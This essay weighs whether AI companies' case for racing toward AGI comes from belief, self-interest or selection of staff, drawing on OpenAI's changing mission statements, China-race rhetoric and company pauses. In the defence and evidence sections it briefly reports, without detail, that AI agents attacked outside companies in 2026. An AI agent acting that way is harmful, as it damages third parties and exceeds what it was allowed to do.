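As a non-profit, OpenAI had to describe its mission in its annual tax return. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the returns for 2016 to 2024. In the 2016 return, OpenAI said it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology", would openly share its plans and capabilities, and was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

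OpenAI dropped the promise to share from its mission statement in 2018. In 2021, it changed its goal from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying safe AI itself. In 2022, it added the word "safely" to its mission of building AI that benefits humanity. In its 2024 tax return, it replaced the whole statement with one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, removing the references to safety and to freedom from financial pressure.

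The 2018 change fits Sutskever's earlier case for becoming less open. It also suited a company that was about to look for investors. The 2021 change described OpenAI as the builder instead of one helper among many. But OpenAI had been trying since 2015 to be the first to build AGI, so the new wording was arguably just more honest.

The 2024 change to OpenAI's mission statement is the hardest to explain by beliefs about AI. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that the money would become debt unless the company restructured. That condition plainly left OpenAI constrained by a need to generate financial return. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who noticed the change, thought it showed that OpenAI was putting profit above safety, and that it would be hard to hold the board accountable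 for safety if the mission didn't mention it.

OpenAI answered that the words had changed "to serve the same goal". It still discussed safety elsewhere, including in its Charter, so removing "safely" from a tax form doesn't show that the company had stopped caring about safety. Gioino overstates the change when she writes that "safely" had been in every earlier return. Her own list shows that it first appeared in 2022, though earlier versions did mention "safe AI technology". The wording of a mission statement is weak evidence of what anyone believes, but the part about money is better evidence of what OpenAI could still promise.

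### The race with China as an argument

Companies also invoked a national race for purposes that had little to do with the danger of AI. In its 2024 reply to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI said he should be competing in the market instead of in court, and added that it was critical for the United States to remain the global leader in AI. In July 2017, when Musk and Brockman were already discussing a for-profit company, Musk had sent Brockman an article about China's AI plans with the comment that they were "maybe another reason to change course". The phrase "another reason" suggests he had already mostly decided to do so.

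Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the biggest technology companies promoted the race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. It draws on research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and others. One example is an essay against AI safety regulation by the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued that the greatest risk of AI was China using it to achieve global dominance.

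Amodei started from much the same fear of China but reached a different conclusion. He wanted tighter export controls, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but by 2026 he also wanted laws that would restrict Anthropic. A company that sells chips abroad has reason to oppose the controls, while a company that buys them at home may have reason to support them. If people who share a fear of China each favor the policy that suits their business, that fear probably has little influence on their positions. Amodei's support for export controls fits this pattern, but his proposals for a slower pace do not.

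Altman's 2026 principles called for democratic decisions about AI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* questions how this would work while AI laboratories were spending millions on lobbying through super PACs, American political groups that can raise unlimited funds.

Scholars had criticised talk of an AI race well before this. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) warns that either an actual race or describing AI development as one could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. It also suggests that researchers help find other ways of describing AI that encourage cooperation. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) likewise argues that describing AI development as an arms race misrepresents the risks and adds new ones, and that falling behind isn't the real danger for any country.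 The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments", since almost any objection can look small beside it.

These criticisms are mainly about the effects of race talk, which can start a race whether or not the speaker is sincere. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also accept that the rhetoric partly reflected reality, because companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead. The criticism is strongest against the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence, since Rendall and colleagues found little sign of this even in 2026.

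### In defence of the companies

Companies may also have changed their reasons because the facts changed. In 2015 nobody knew that the most capable models would cost billions of dollars to train. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, and Musk agreed about the amount in his 2018 emails. By 2025 the best Chinese models were less than a year behind American ones, which gave American companies a reason to worry about China that they hadn't had ten years earlier. Amodei supported a slower pace after AI had begun to speed up AI research and agents had attacked outside companies. In each case, an honest person might have added the new reason to the old ones.

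An argument can also be both self-serving and correct. The trial record shows that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent Musk the January 2016 email warning against open-sourcing AI. Hassabis had an obvious interest in discouraging a new competitor, but the essay he linked to was by Scott Alexander, who had no company to protect. Musk had a similar interest when he signed the 2023 letter, but many people with no AI company also wanted a pause. Stuart Russell was charging Musk's lawyers $5,000 an hour when he testified that a "winner take all" struggle over AI threatened humanity, but people can take his warning seriously without trusting those lawyers.

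Motives matter for one premise, a company's claim that it is careful and will stop when it should, because the company's interests are part of the evidence. How fast takeoff will be and how hard alignment is don't depend on who is speaking, and outsiders can examine the evidence for themselves. A reader can therefore accept Anthropic's account of the danger and still doubt that Anthropic would give up its position to avoid that danger.

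### Who joins and who leaves

Selection could lead a large majority of a company's staff to agree even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 researchers think a careful company should lead. If 30 of those 100 join such companies and only 9 of the other 900 do, supporters make up 77% of the companies' staff, compared with 10% of the field. If five of the doubters later resign, the figure rises to 88%.

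Some beliefs seem to have come before the interests they might have served. In his May 2015 email to Musk, the first in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman already wanted someone other than Google to build AI first. OpenAI didn't exist yet, so he wasn't defending it. Anthropic's founders and Leike also acted on their beliefs when they left OpenAI, and their departures made it easier for OpenAI to hold its position.

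The need for money also affects which organisations stay in the race. If Musk and Altman were right about the cost, a company that refused outside investment would have dropped out, and governments wouldn't now be asking its chief executive how to run the race. The surviving companies would all have accepted investors and wanted to compete, however their founders felt at the start. Some of those still competing may feel that they can't stop. PC Gamer reports that Russell testified about concerns at Google DeepMind that it was in a race it couldn't pull out of.

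### Evidence that separates the explanations

A company's statement that careful companies should lead fits all three explanations equally well, as does raising billions of dollars, so neither is a reason to prefer one explanation. Private messages about safety seem more convincing than public ones, but many of OpenAI's early messages were to Musk, a major donor who feared AI, and a company trying to please him would also have written about safety.

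A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than its arguments are, but how much better depends on the pressure it was under. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company is equally likely to be acting from fear of AI or from self-interest. After its agents attack someone, a frightened company might have a 90% chance of pausing for two weeks, and a self-interested one a 60% chance, because it wants to avoid lawsuits and regulation. Seeing the pause should raise the probability of fear only from 50% to 60%. Now suppose that when nobody outside has noticed a problem, a frightened company has a 20% chance of giving up months of progress and a self-interested one has a 2% chance. Seeing that sacrifice should raise the probability of fear from 50% to 91%. Most of the 2026 pauses were closer to the first example.

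OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat stronger evidence, because the problem appeared in its own tests and the delay affected its flagship product. But by then outsiders were watching OpenAI closely. Anthropic was under much less pressure when it held back the first version of Claude in 2022, months before ChatGPT showed how much such a product could be worth. That decision is hard to explain by commercial interest, unless Anthropic didn't realise what it was giving up.

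Decisions that leaders make against their own interests can't show whether their arguments came from belief or from selection, because if people who disagree with a company leave it, those who remain in charge are sincere too. It helps to look at whether people change their minds without leaving. Amodei changed his mind about the pace of AI while running one of the leading companies. Neither he nor Altman has changed his mind about whether his company should be among the leaders, and anyone in their position who did would probably have to resign.
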